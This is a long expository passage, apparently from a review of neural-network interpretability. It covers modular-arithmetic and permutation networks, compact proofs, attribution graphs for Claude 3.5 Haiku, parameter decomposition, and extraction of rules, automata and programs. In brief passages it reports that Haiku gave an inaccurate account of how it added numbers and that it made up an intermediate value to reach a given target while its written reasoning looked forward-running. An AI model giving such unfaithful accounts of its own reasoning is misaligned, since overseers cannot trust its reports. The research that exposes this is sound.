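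*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a more general description that would cover these different solutions. It notes that earlier studies had found three to eight frequencies in one-layer transformers, while in simple MLPs they had found about half as many frequencies as there are numbers in the modular system. Even if one description fits all these networks, it will not specify which frequencies a particular network uses.

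### Two accounts of the same permutation networks

Researchers have also disagreed about networks with the same design and the same task. The task is to combine two permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects into the single permutation that has the same effect. There are 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible pairs.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks with representation theory, a branch of mathematics that assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each permutation a, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the permutations. In their account, a network with one hidden layer looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them and gives each possible answer c the score

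score(c) = tr(ρ(a) × ρ(b) × ρ(c)⁻¹)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when c is the right answer. The clock method is a special case, in which the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 × cos(w(a + b − c)).

Formulas based on two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in the main network's output scores. When Chughtai and colleagues replaced the relevant neuron activations with the predicted matrix entries, the loss fell by 70%. They found the same general method in networks trained on other tasks of this kind, but networks that differed only in their random starting weights often used different sets of matrices.

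Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks of the same design on the same task and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in a simple case where each "matrix" is just 1 or −1. They concluded that the neurons instead test, for example, whether the combined permutation moves object 1 to place 5. The set of all permutations that do this is a coset.

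Suppose the first permutation moves object 1 to place 2. The combined permutation then moves object 1 to place 5 only if the second permutation moves the object in place 2 to place 5. A neuron can test this by assigning the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five intermediate places. It adds the value of the place where the first permutation puts object 1, and subtracts the value of the place from which the second permutation fills place 5. If the places match, the total is 2 − 2 = 0. If the second permutation fills place 5 from place 4 instead, the total is 2 − (−2) = 4, and the neuron activates to rule out object 1 ending up in place 5.

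A ReLU also returns zero for negative totals, so one neuron misses some mismatches. A second neuron with the signs reversed detects those, and together the two compute an absolute value. The answers for all 25 combinations of object and place identify the permutation.

If this account is correct, replacing the network's ReLUs with absolute values should make it work better. When Stander and colleagues made this change, accuracy stayed at 100% and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They also argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits their account equally well. For example, the number of cosets that two permutations share correlates with the trace in the earlier formula, so a network that counts cosets would also produce scores that resemble the trace.

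Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both groups had correctly described individual neurons but hadn't fully explained how the neurons work together. They found that the matrices rearrange a small set of vectors, much as the permutations rearrange objects. The most common set of matrices has five such vectors, and the network needs at least one neuron for each ordered pair, or 25 in all.

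This explains why networks learn those matrices more often than another set of the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The other set needs at least ten vectors and therefore 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network they knew the coset account could not describe, and got results in the same direction as before. The interventions could have exposed a bad explanation, but passing them was only weak evidence for any particular explanation.

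### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies a stricter test, using an explanation of a network to prove a minimum accuracy across all possible inputs. Running the network on every input also proves this, but it takes a long time and requires no understanding of how the network works. A good explanation should make the proof much shorter without lowering the guaranteed accuracy much.

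Such a proof can compare the network with a simplified version that follows the explanation exactly. Suppose the simplified version scores the right answer 3 points above every other answer, and the differences between the two networks can reduce this lead by at most 2 points. Then the real network must also be right. If the differences could reduce the lead by as much as 4 points, the proof would have to count the input as wrong, even if the real network gets it right.

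Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head and no MLP. The head gives about 3.4 times more attention to a number than to the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to, so the network usually outputs the largest number. The table gives averages across the 151 networks.

| Method of proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
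|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Analyse attention, copying and the direct path separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to avoid checking combinations | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the direct path, with a careful limit on the error | 2 million | 63.3% |
| The same approximation with a crude limit on the error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The direct path is the route from the last number to the output that bypasses the attention head. The second proof is about four million times shorter than running every input and loses less than five percentage points. Shorter proofs relied on more of the explanation but gave weaker guarantees, because the explanation leaves out small effects in the real network.

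Those leftovers caused the main difficulty. The attention scores come from a product of several matrices, which is very close to a simple pattern that depends only on the size of each number. But when the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their upper bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

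For example, if 1,000 errors are each 0.01 in size and all have the same sign, they add up to 10. If their signs are random and independent, the total is typically only about 0.3. A proof must allow for a total of 10 unless it can show why the errors partly cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for the cancellation. They suggest estimating the typical error instead, but the result would no longer be guaranteed.

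Wu and colleagues applied the same test to 100 permutation networks. Proofs based on the coset account never guaranteed an accuracy above 0%. Proofs based on their own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, and took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. The guarantee was near zero for about half of the networks, many of which departed from the account in specific ways, such as lacking neurons for some of the pairs of vectors.

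A proof with a high guarantee strongly supports an explanation because it covers every input. A low guarantee is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their coset proofs may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions, and that the coset account still explains part of what the networks do.

### What made these networks explainable

In all these tasks, researchers could run every possible input and knew the relevant mathematics in advance. The correct rule was short and exact, and each network had only one layer and a single task. Stander and colleagues list similar advantages and say the work was still difficult, and Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual analysis.

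A network trained on modular multiplication can look complicated or simple depending on the mathematics used to analyze it. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that networks trained on this task used all frequencies about equally, but it did not attempt a full explanation. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the lack of an obvious pattern to analyzing the networks with frequencies suited to addition. Relabeling each number by its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed number must be raised to produce it, turns multiplication into addition and makes the network's structure simple.

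For example, the powers of 2 modulo 5 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, for exponents 0, 1, 2 and 3. To multiply 3 by 4, one adds their exponents, 3 and 2, to get 5. The powers repeat every four steps, so an exponent of 5 is equivalent to an exponent of 1, and the answer is 2, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 5. A researcher who had never heard of discrete logarithms might have concluded that the same weights had no simple structure.

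For some tasks, it may even be possible to work out the solution before training. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) aims to do this for permutations and related tasks, using only the multiplication table and the way the permutations rearrange the inputs. But tasks like writing an essay or recognising a cat have no such table.

### Networks built to be explained

Developers can start with a network they understand instead of trying to explain one after ordinary training. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, do this for classifying textures in images. They set the initial weights so that the network carries out a known procedure, the scattering transform. The transform applies filters that respond to patterns of different sizes and directions, takes the strength of each response, can filter the results again, and averages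 over regions of the image to describe the texture.

They then train the network on real images but limit how far the weights can move from their starting values. Under a stability condition, this restriction also lets them prove an upper bound on the gap between the network's error on training images and its error on new ones. The bound is proportional to the permitted distance and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training images.

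Zhang and colleagues say that the trained network "roughly retains" the original interpretation. The two-neuron network from the first section shows what this might mean. If training changed the bias of h2 from −1 to −0.9, the outputs for the four inputs would change from 0, 1, 1 and 0 to 0, 0.8, 0.8 and −0.2. The network would still add the inputs and subtract twice the excess, but the excess would be measured over 0.9 instead of 1. In a large network, many small changes might combine into something harder to describe, so a limit on distance alone doesn't guarantee that every step keeps its original role. The method also can't show what a network would have learned without the limit.

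Another approach, which Barez and colleagues class as "interpretability by design", is to train language models so that their circuits are easier to read. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers with most of their weights fixed at zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections. They then removed the parts of the model that weren't needed for each of several simple tasks, and found small circuits whose parts often had a clear meaning. Models with fewer nonzero weights were easier to interpret but performed worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had not found a way to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

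## Tracing computations in large language models

Commercial language models are far too large to explain as completely as researchers have explained small networks. Researchers can instead try the more modest task of tracing how a model reaches one answer to one prompt. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for this and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the company had released the previous October. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from the words of a prompt to the model's next token.

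### How to build an attribution graph

MLPs are the main obstacle to tracing computations. A feature usually involves many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so it is hard to tell how much a feature before an MLP contributes to one after it. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (Dunefsky et al., 2024) avoids this problem by using transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input with only a few hidden units active at a time.

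Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer version. Each entry, which they call a feature, reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W(enc, ℓ) × x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W(dec, 1→ℓ) × a(1) + … + W(dec, ℓ→ℓ) × a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the list of feature activations and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU returns its input if it is above a threshold and zero otherwise. The rest of the method has six steps:

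1. Replace every MLP with the transcoder. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token.
2. Run the chosen prompt, measure how far each predicted MLP output is from the real one, and add the difference back as a fixed error term.
3. Record where each attention head attends on this prompt, and keep those attention weights fixed. Do the same for the factors that rescale the residual stream.
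4. Calculate the direct effect of each active feature on each later one. With everything else fixed, this is just a(s) × w, where a(s) is the earlier feature's activation and w is the total strength of the connections between the two.
5. Remove the features and connections with little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Then group similar features by hand.
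6. Change some features in the original model, and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

If we treat the example network's neurons as features, then in the graph for the input (1, 1), h1 has an effect of +2 on the output and h2 has an effect of −2. Each input has an effect of +1 on both neurons.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Haiku completes a simple prompt, "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They found a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin", as well as a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", so it does use the intermediate step.

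### The same output by different steps

With the error terms in place, the substitute model gives exactly the same output as the original on the chosen prompt. Without them, it is much less accurate. In tests on an 18-layer research model, the substitute with the best transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, excluding prompts where the original was very confident.

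Even a transcoder with no error might work differently from the MLP it replaces. Suppose one learns to predict the example network's output from the four input pairs. It could add together the features f1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and f2 = ReLU(x2 − x1). Their sum is correct in all four cases, and the sparsity penalty would favour these features because they are active less often than h1 and h2. But this transcoder subtracts one input from the other, while the network adds them, so halving both inputs at (1, 1) raises the network's output from 0 to 1 and leaves the transcoder's at 0.

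This is why the interventions in step 6 matter. Ameisen and colleagues found that a feature's influence on another feature in the graph predicted fairly well the effect of ablating it in the original model, with a rank correlation of 0.72. One layer after an intervention, the substitute and the original changed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. The published case studies use coarser tests that change whole groups of features, usually at the layer with the largest effect, and check the direction of the resulting change.

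### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and they say even these capture only a small part of what the model does.

Attention is the largest omission. Because the method fixes where each head attends, the graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended there. On the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Haiku connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer "Sally". It leaves out the step in which a head attends to "Sally" because it follows an earlier "Aunt", which researchers had already explained in much smaller models. Similarly, when Haiku chose 1945 from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph led back to the letter B next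 to the right date, without showing how the model identified that date as right. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* published an extension that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds this information to the graphs.

The error terms can also hide the computation. When Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, the model still refused, but the graph at the scrambled words consisted almost entirely of error terms. A safety auditor would care about such prompts. The graphs also omit inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can matter. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and familiar names suppress them. The explanation for why the model invents a fact may therefore depend on features missing from the graph.

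### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition suits this method because researchers can run every case. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active. For 36 + 59, the graph has parallel paths. One uses approximate values, with features for "about 36" and "about 60" leading to a feature for "the sum is about 92". Another uses only the last digits, with a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leading to "the sum ends in 5". A third path has intermediate precision.

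The rough path doesn't need to be very accurate. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the sum is between 88 and 97 and ends in 5, it must be 95.

The model needs the intermediate "6 plus 9" feature because of how neurons and transcoder features work. Before its threshold, a feature that reads the two numbers separately has the value p(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c. It follows that

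p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4)

If a feature for "the sum is 5" is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, its activations for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must add up to the same high total. It would therefore also respond to at least one of those sums, neither of which equals 5. The model therefore needs at least two steps, and it first recognises particular pairs of digits, much as people memorise the addition table.

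To test the paths, the researchers reversed the sign of the features for "ends in 6". This disrupted the last-digit path and left the rough path mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The test supports the claim that the paths are separate better than it supports any explanation of the exact wrong answer. Adding 9 to 9 would explain the final 8, but reversing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that adding 6 to 6 would suggest.

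The "6 plus 9" feature also works outside arithmetic problems. In one citation, Haiku had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before, with no sign of that procedure beyond the memorised sum of 6 and 9. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. The graph is incomplete, so the model could still have a carrying step that the graph misses. But an intervention test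 supported the rough path, which the model's explanation leaves out.

### Heuristics or trigonometry?

Nikankin and colleagues (2024) described arithmetic in language models quite differently. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they concluded that models use a "bag of heuristics", in which each neuron recognises a simple pattern in the numbers or their result and raises the scores of answers that fit. For example, one neuron responds to results from 4 to 6 and promotes "5", "05" and "005". No single neuron finds the answer, but their combined contributions give the right answer the most support.

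Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, instead describe something close to the clock method of the small modular-addition networks. In their account, a model represents a number n by its size and its position on four circles:

n, and cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

These nine values trace a helix, and the model adds numbers by combining their helices. On the circle with T = 10, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324 degrees. They add up to 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which is the position of 5. On the circle with T = 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. In the model studied most closely, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer.

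These accounts are more compatible than they sound. Let s be the sum, and consider a neuron that computes

ReLU(cos(2π(s − 5)/10) − 0.9)

The cosine is 1 when s ends in 5 and 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6, so the neuron is active only for sums that end in 5. It is correct to call the neuron either a heuristic or part of a trigonometric calculation. Ameisen and colleagues found that some of their features resemble the neurons Kantamneni and Tegmark had described with waves. They also found features for answers that begin with certain digits, such as 95, which waves don't describe well. The helix seems to describe well how the model represents numbers, while the heuristics seem to better describe the units that read them.

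Researchers disagree over whether the model follows one general procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix for the sum in all three models they studied, and infer from this that all three use the clock method. The helix is evidence that the models represent the sum, but it doesn't show how they compute it. The networks that used the pizza method also placed numbers on circles, so the circles alone can't identify the algorithm.

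Different models may also add in different ways. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), models trained from scratch on addition develop circular representations when they must produce the answer in several tokens. When the answer is a single token, several strategies work, and the representation depends on the optimiser, the routine that adjusts the weights. *Close enough?* (2026) reviews one study in which MLPs estimate the size of an answer while attention layers do the modular arithmetic, and another in which models have separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. The first resembles the paths in Haiku, and the second is closer to the method taught in schools.

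### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

A transcoder is a new network trained to imitate part of the original model. Parameter decomposition instead splits the model's own weights into pieces that add up to the original weights. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) explain in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that earlier versions needed too much computation or were too sensitive to their settings to work on anything but small models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) extended the approach to a complete but small language model.

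Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, plus a small remainder:

W = u1 × v1ᵀ + u2 × v2ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece reads the input along one direction, v, and writes along one direction, u. In the example network, all four input weights are 1, so one piece can contain them all. It reads x1 + x2 and sends the result to both neurons.

Training looks for pieces that let the model use as few of them as possible on any one input. A second network learns to predict which pieces matter at each token. The model's output should stay the same when any combination of the other pieces is wholly or partly removed, and the method tests this by searching for the combination that does the most damage.

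The example network shows why that is necessary. At (1, 1), the intact network outputs 0. Removing the contributions of both h1 and h2 also gives 0, so if we only removed them together, both would seem unimportant. But removing h1 alone gives −2 and removing h2 alone gives 2, which shows that the network uses both and that their effects cancel.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, decomposing the 28 million outside its vocabulary tables. They found about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model used 205 on a typical token. Giving the method more capacity did not produce more active pieces, whereas transcoders split their features further as their dictionaries grow. The pieces also cover attention. One pair made several heads in the same layer attend to recent tokens, so studying each head separately would have split a single mechanism into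 parts.

The accuracy is still modest. When the model used only the pieces judged important, its loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level it had reached after about a tenth of its training. That is comparable to an earlier result for a large SAE in GPT-4, but that SAE replaced only one layer.

Their analysis of the sentence "The princess lost her crown" has consequences for other circuit studies. They looked for the parts of the model that make it predict "her", once with the search for harmful combinations and once without. The intact model gives "her" a probability of 0.586.

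| Search for harmful combinations | Pieces in the circuit | Probability of "her" using the circuit | Under harmful combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |
| No | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |

The six-piece circuit is easy to understand. Four pieces carry the princess's gender to the next word, and two detect the verb and signal that a pronoun may follow. The circuit also works if "lady" replaces "princess". But it leaves out the many pieces that suppress other answers, and it gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does. Judged by its output alone, it would seem nearly complete. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have this fault, since most methods for finding them don't search for harmful combinations.

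In the comments on the Alignment Forum post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a reader worried that a method that favours rarely used pieces might miss mechanisms that are active much of the time, which could include those behind deception. The method did find a pair of pieces for attending to recent tokens, each necessary at more than 96% of tokens, which is somewhat reassuring. It is still unclear whether the method would find a complicated mechanism that is always active.

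### Longer reasoning and automated tracing

An attribution graph explains one token. Lindsey and colleagues say a trained person can usually get the overall picture from a graph in one to two hours, and that follow-up tests take longer. At that rate, a chain of reasoning 1,000 tokens long would take at least 1,000 hours. Attention adds to the difficulty, because a model that reasons in writing keeps drawing on what it wrote earlier. A graph that treats attention as fixed could show that an answer came from a number three paragraphs back, but not why the model used that number rather than another.

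A graph of a single step can still be useful. In one case, Haiku had to show its working for a problem with a target answer. Its written reasoning ran forwards, but the graph showed that it worked backwards from the target and made up an intermediate value that would lead there.

AI agents could in principle do much of this work. Anthropic released its tracing software for other researchers in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), and a July 2025 note describes agents that use interpretability tools to audit models. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* automates the reading of attribution graphs for short factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. The paper doesn't claim that its method works on long reasoning, and the method doesn't model where attention goes. Agents had more success in 2026 with the narrower task of describing single neurons, as in the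 study by Tigges and colleagues. Bushnaq and colleagues still traced their circuits by hand and list automation as future work. Barez and colleagues warn that models may develop reasoning that nobody can yet trace, which would widen the gap between what models do and what people understand.

An agent would save time but wouldn't remove the need for tests. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled several addition features when they looked only at text examples, and noticed the mistakes when they checked the full grid of sums. An agent could make the same mistakes thousands of times on topics such as refusal, where there is no such grid to check against.

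### From one prompt to a rule

Even a perfect graph for one prompt may not show how the network handles another. In the example network, the graph for (0, 1) runs from x2 to h1 to the output and omits h2, which is inactive. The graph for (1, 0) is the same with x1 in place of x2. Someone who had seen only these two graphs would conclude that the network adds its inputs, which is wrong for (1, 1).

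One response is to look for features that recur across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no feature active on all twelve. The prompts might still share a mechanism that feature splitting hides. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the overlap they measure as a lower bound on how far a mechanism generalises.

Another approach is to study the virtual weights between features, which are the same for every prompt. Researchers can filter out interference weights by keeping only pairs of features that often activate together, but this also discards cases where one feature reliably prevents another from activating. The connections for addition were mostly readable because the researchers could restrict them to features active on the 10,000 sums.

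Bushnaq and colleagues propose a condition for combining explanations. If one set of pieces explains the answer to one prompt and another set explains the answer to a second, the model should still give both answers when it runs on the two sets together. This excludes trivial explanations that invent a separate piece for every prompt, because such pieces would interfere with one another. When "prince" replaced "princess" in the prompt, the two explanations shared 95 of the larger circuit's 150 pieces, in the same positions. But their decomposition meets the condition only approximately. The harmful combinations found by a short search changed the model's predictions moderately, and those found by a search sixteen times as long changed them drastically. They do not know how large these changes can be before an explanation stops being useful.

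Arithmetic also shows that a rule can apply more narrowly than it appears to. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) studied a small Llama model trained further on addition. The last digits of the two numbers were easy to read from its activations, but the last digit of their sum was almost absent. Improving the model's representations did not stop its accuracy from collapsing on numbers with more digits than it had trained on. This result doesn't settle whether the model lacked a general procedure for adding or could not represent the longer numbers well enough to apply one.

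## Extracting rules, automata and programs

Attribution graphs explain a language model's answer to one prompt at a time. An older line of work tries to replace a whole network with a readable procedure that gives the same outputs, such as a list of rules or a short program. Researchers began working on this seriously in the 1990s, when neural networks often predicted better than rule-based methods but nobody could tell from the weights what a network had learned.

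### Rules from the weights

Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gives a simple case. A neuron has five inputs, each on (1) or off (0), and it outputs 1 when

6 × x1 + 4 × x2 + 4 × x3 + 0 × x4 − 4 × x5 > 9

Three rules describe it completely. The output is 1 if:

- x1, x2 and x3 are on
- x1 and x2 are on and x5 is off
- x1 and x3 are on and x5 is off

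The second rule holds because the total is then at least 10, whatever x3 and x4 are. Without the condition on x5, the total could fall to 6 and the rule would fail.

A search for such rules has 3ⁿ candidates for n inputs, or about 3.5 billion for 20 inputs, because each input can appear in a rule as on, as off or not at all. The search is easier for a single neuron, because the sign of each weight shows whether turning that input on raises or lowers the neuron's total. Each input then needs to be considered in only one state or left out, which leaves 2ⁿ candidates, or about a million for 20 inputs. Many methods therefore extracted rules for one neuron at a time and then combined them, on the assumption that every hidden neuron is either on or off.

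For the example network, that assumption leads to the incorrect "or" and "and" account from the first section, because it ignores the difference between h1 = 1 and h1 = 2. Craven warned that hidden neurons often use such graded values. Rule sets built neuron by neuron also tend to grow with the network, even when the function it computes is no more complicated.

### Trees grown by questioning the network

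Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduces TREPAN, an algorithm that treats the network as a black box, ignoring its weights, and builds a decision tree, a branching series of tests on the input that ends in an answer.

Algorithms that learn trees directly from data run short of examples, because every test divides the data and few cases reach the lower branches. TREPAN makes up new inputs that satisfy all the tests on a branch and gets the network to label them, so it can consider at least 1,000 cases before choosing each test. It always extends the branch with the highest value of

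reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the branch and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A branch that receives 40% of inputs with 90% agreement scores 0.04, so it comes before one that receives 5% with 50% agreement, which scores 0.025.

Fidelity is also the measure for the finished tree, calculated as the percentage of test inputs on which the tree and the network give the same answer, right or wrong. Craven and Shavlik limited their trees to 15 tests and compared them with trees that a standard algorithm, C4.5, learned from the data. All figures are percentages.

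| Task | Network's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's fidelity | C4.5 tree's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 81.8 | 94.1 | 71.0 |
| Gene promoters in DNA | 90.6 | 87.6 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 91.4 | 92.4 | 90.3 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 89.2 |

The extracted trees beat the C4.5 trees on every task, so the network's labels were useful. But on gene promoters, the extracted tree agreed with the correct answers (87.6%) more often than it agreed with the network (85.7%).

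Fidelity compares only outputs, so even full fidelity can't show what algorithm a network uses. The rule "output 1 when exactly one input is on" agrees with the example network on all four inputs. Written as a decision tree, the rule tests x1 and then tests x2 on each branch. The network instead adds the inputs and subtracts twice the amount by which their sum exceeds one.

The score also depends on which inputs are tested. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and any value above 0.5 counts as on, including the output. The same rule has a fidelity of only 75%. At (0.4, 0.4), for example, neither input is on, but the network outputs 0.8, which counts as on.

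### Automata from recurrent networks

Recurrent networks, the standard networks for text before transformers, read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a hidden state after each. A finite automaton works similarly but has a fixed list of states, so it is a natural replacement for a recurrent network. Barez and colleagues see a resemblance between the early work on extracting automata and today's search for circuits in language models.

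The early methods divided the space of hidden states into cells and treated each cell as one state of the automaton. Splitting each neuron's range into just two intervals gives 2⁵⁰ cells for 50 neurons. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) tried a 1996 method of this kind on their networks. After 1,000 seconds it had not produced a complete automaton, and the partial automata it produced often had more than 60,000 states.

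They turned instead to L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning an automaton from a teacher who can answer two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a given string belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, the learner asks whether a proposed automaton is correct, and if not, the teacher returns a string on which the automaton fails.

Suppose a network accepts strings with an even number of 1s. It accepts the empty string and rejects "1", so the automaton needs at least two states. It accepts "11", as it does the empty string, and further queries suggest that a second 1 always leads back to the first state. L* then constructs a two-state automaton and uses an equivalence query to check whether it matches the network.

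Running the network on a string answers a membership query, but no practical method can compare the network with an automaton on every possible string. Weiss and colleagues therefore build a second, rougher automaton by grouping the network's hidden states, starting with a single group. When this automaton and the L* automaton disagree about a string, the researchers run the network on it. If the L* automaton is wrong, the string becomes a counterexample; otherwise, they split a group and compare again. Every counterexample is therefore a string that the L* automaton and the network classify differently. However, both automata could still differ from the network when they agree with each other. In one experiment, the method stopped at a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

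In 36 of 54 experiments with networks trained on small, randomly generated languages, the method recovered exactly the language that the network was meant to learn. On a harder language, simple email addresses, one network made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that this network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign, while 400 seconds of random sampling found no such error. However, the method could not find a good automaton for the network. The last one it proposed had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings, which suggests that the network had learned something far more complicated than the rule for an email address.

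Another network had learned to check whether brackets balance. Each proposed automaton was correct up to some depth of nesting, and almost every counterexample extended that depth by one level. At depth 8, the automaton agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training strings. The search also found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. No finite automaton can check brackets at every depth, because it would need a separate state for every possible number of open brackets. A finite automaton therefore could not completely describe even a network that checked brackets correctly at every depth.

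An accurate automaton shows which string prefixes the network treats as equivalent, but not how the network stores that information or how its neurons compute the next state.

### Programs from hidden states

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, went further inside the network. Their method, MIPS, produces a Python program from a recurrent network in four steps:

1. Search for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly.
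2. Rewrite its weights in a simpler form that leaves the outputs unchanged, much as one can rotate the coordinates of a residual stream.
3. Group the hidden states into clusters, and try to read each cluster as a set of bits or whole numbers.
4. List how the clusters follow one another, and look for the shortest formulas that reproduce the list.

For the addition of binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS read as two bits. One was the digit to output and the other was the carry. With c and d as the next digits of the two numbers, the program updates them like this:

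output = carry XOR c XOR d

new carry = 1 if carry + c + d > 1, otherwise 0

To add 3 and 1 (11 and 01 in binary), it starts from the right, where 1 and 1 give an output of 0 and a carry of 1. The next digits, 1 and 0, with that carry, again give 0 and a carry of 1. The final carry makes the result 100, which is 4. Engineers call this procedure a ripple-carry adder.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo failed to solve from examples. The conditions were favourable, because Michaud and colleagues had discarded every task that the recurrent network did not learn perfectly. MIPS failed on some tasks because noise put a few wrong entries in the list of transitions, so no exact formula fitted. It failed on others, such as finding the most frequent number so far, because the network used continuous quantities that don't form clusters.

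This is better evidence about the learned logic than a TREPAN tree, because the program's variables come from the network's own states. But a small MLP computes each state from the previous one, and MIPS replaces that MLP with whatever short formula gives the same results. The adder's "XOR" therefore hides the kind of computation that the example network performs with h1 and h2.

The program's readability also depends on the second step. For the sum of the last five numbers, one version of the code starts from constants such as 198 and 483 and mixes its five variables at every step. After the weights are simplified, the code just stores the last five numbers and adds them. Both versions produce identical outputs, and the simplification changes only the coordinates of the hidden state, so it is reasonable to count them as the same computation, even though only the simplified version would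 help a reader.

### Formulas that fit the outputs

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The user chooses the building blocks, such as addition, multiplication and cosine. The program then tries many combinations and ranks the short, accurate ones highest.

On the four rows of the example network, it could return x1 + x2 − 2 × x1 × x2 or the shorter |x1 − x2|, both of which fit perfectly. A preference for short formulas would select the second. But at (0.5, 0.5) the first gives 0.5, the second gives 0 and the network gives 1, so neither formula is the one the network computes.

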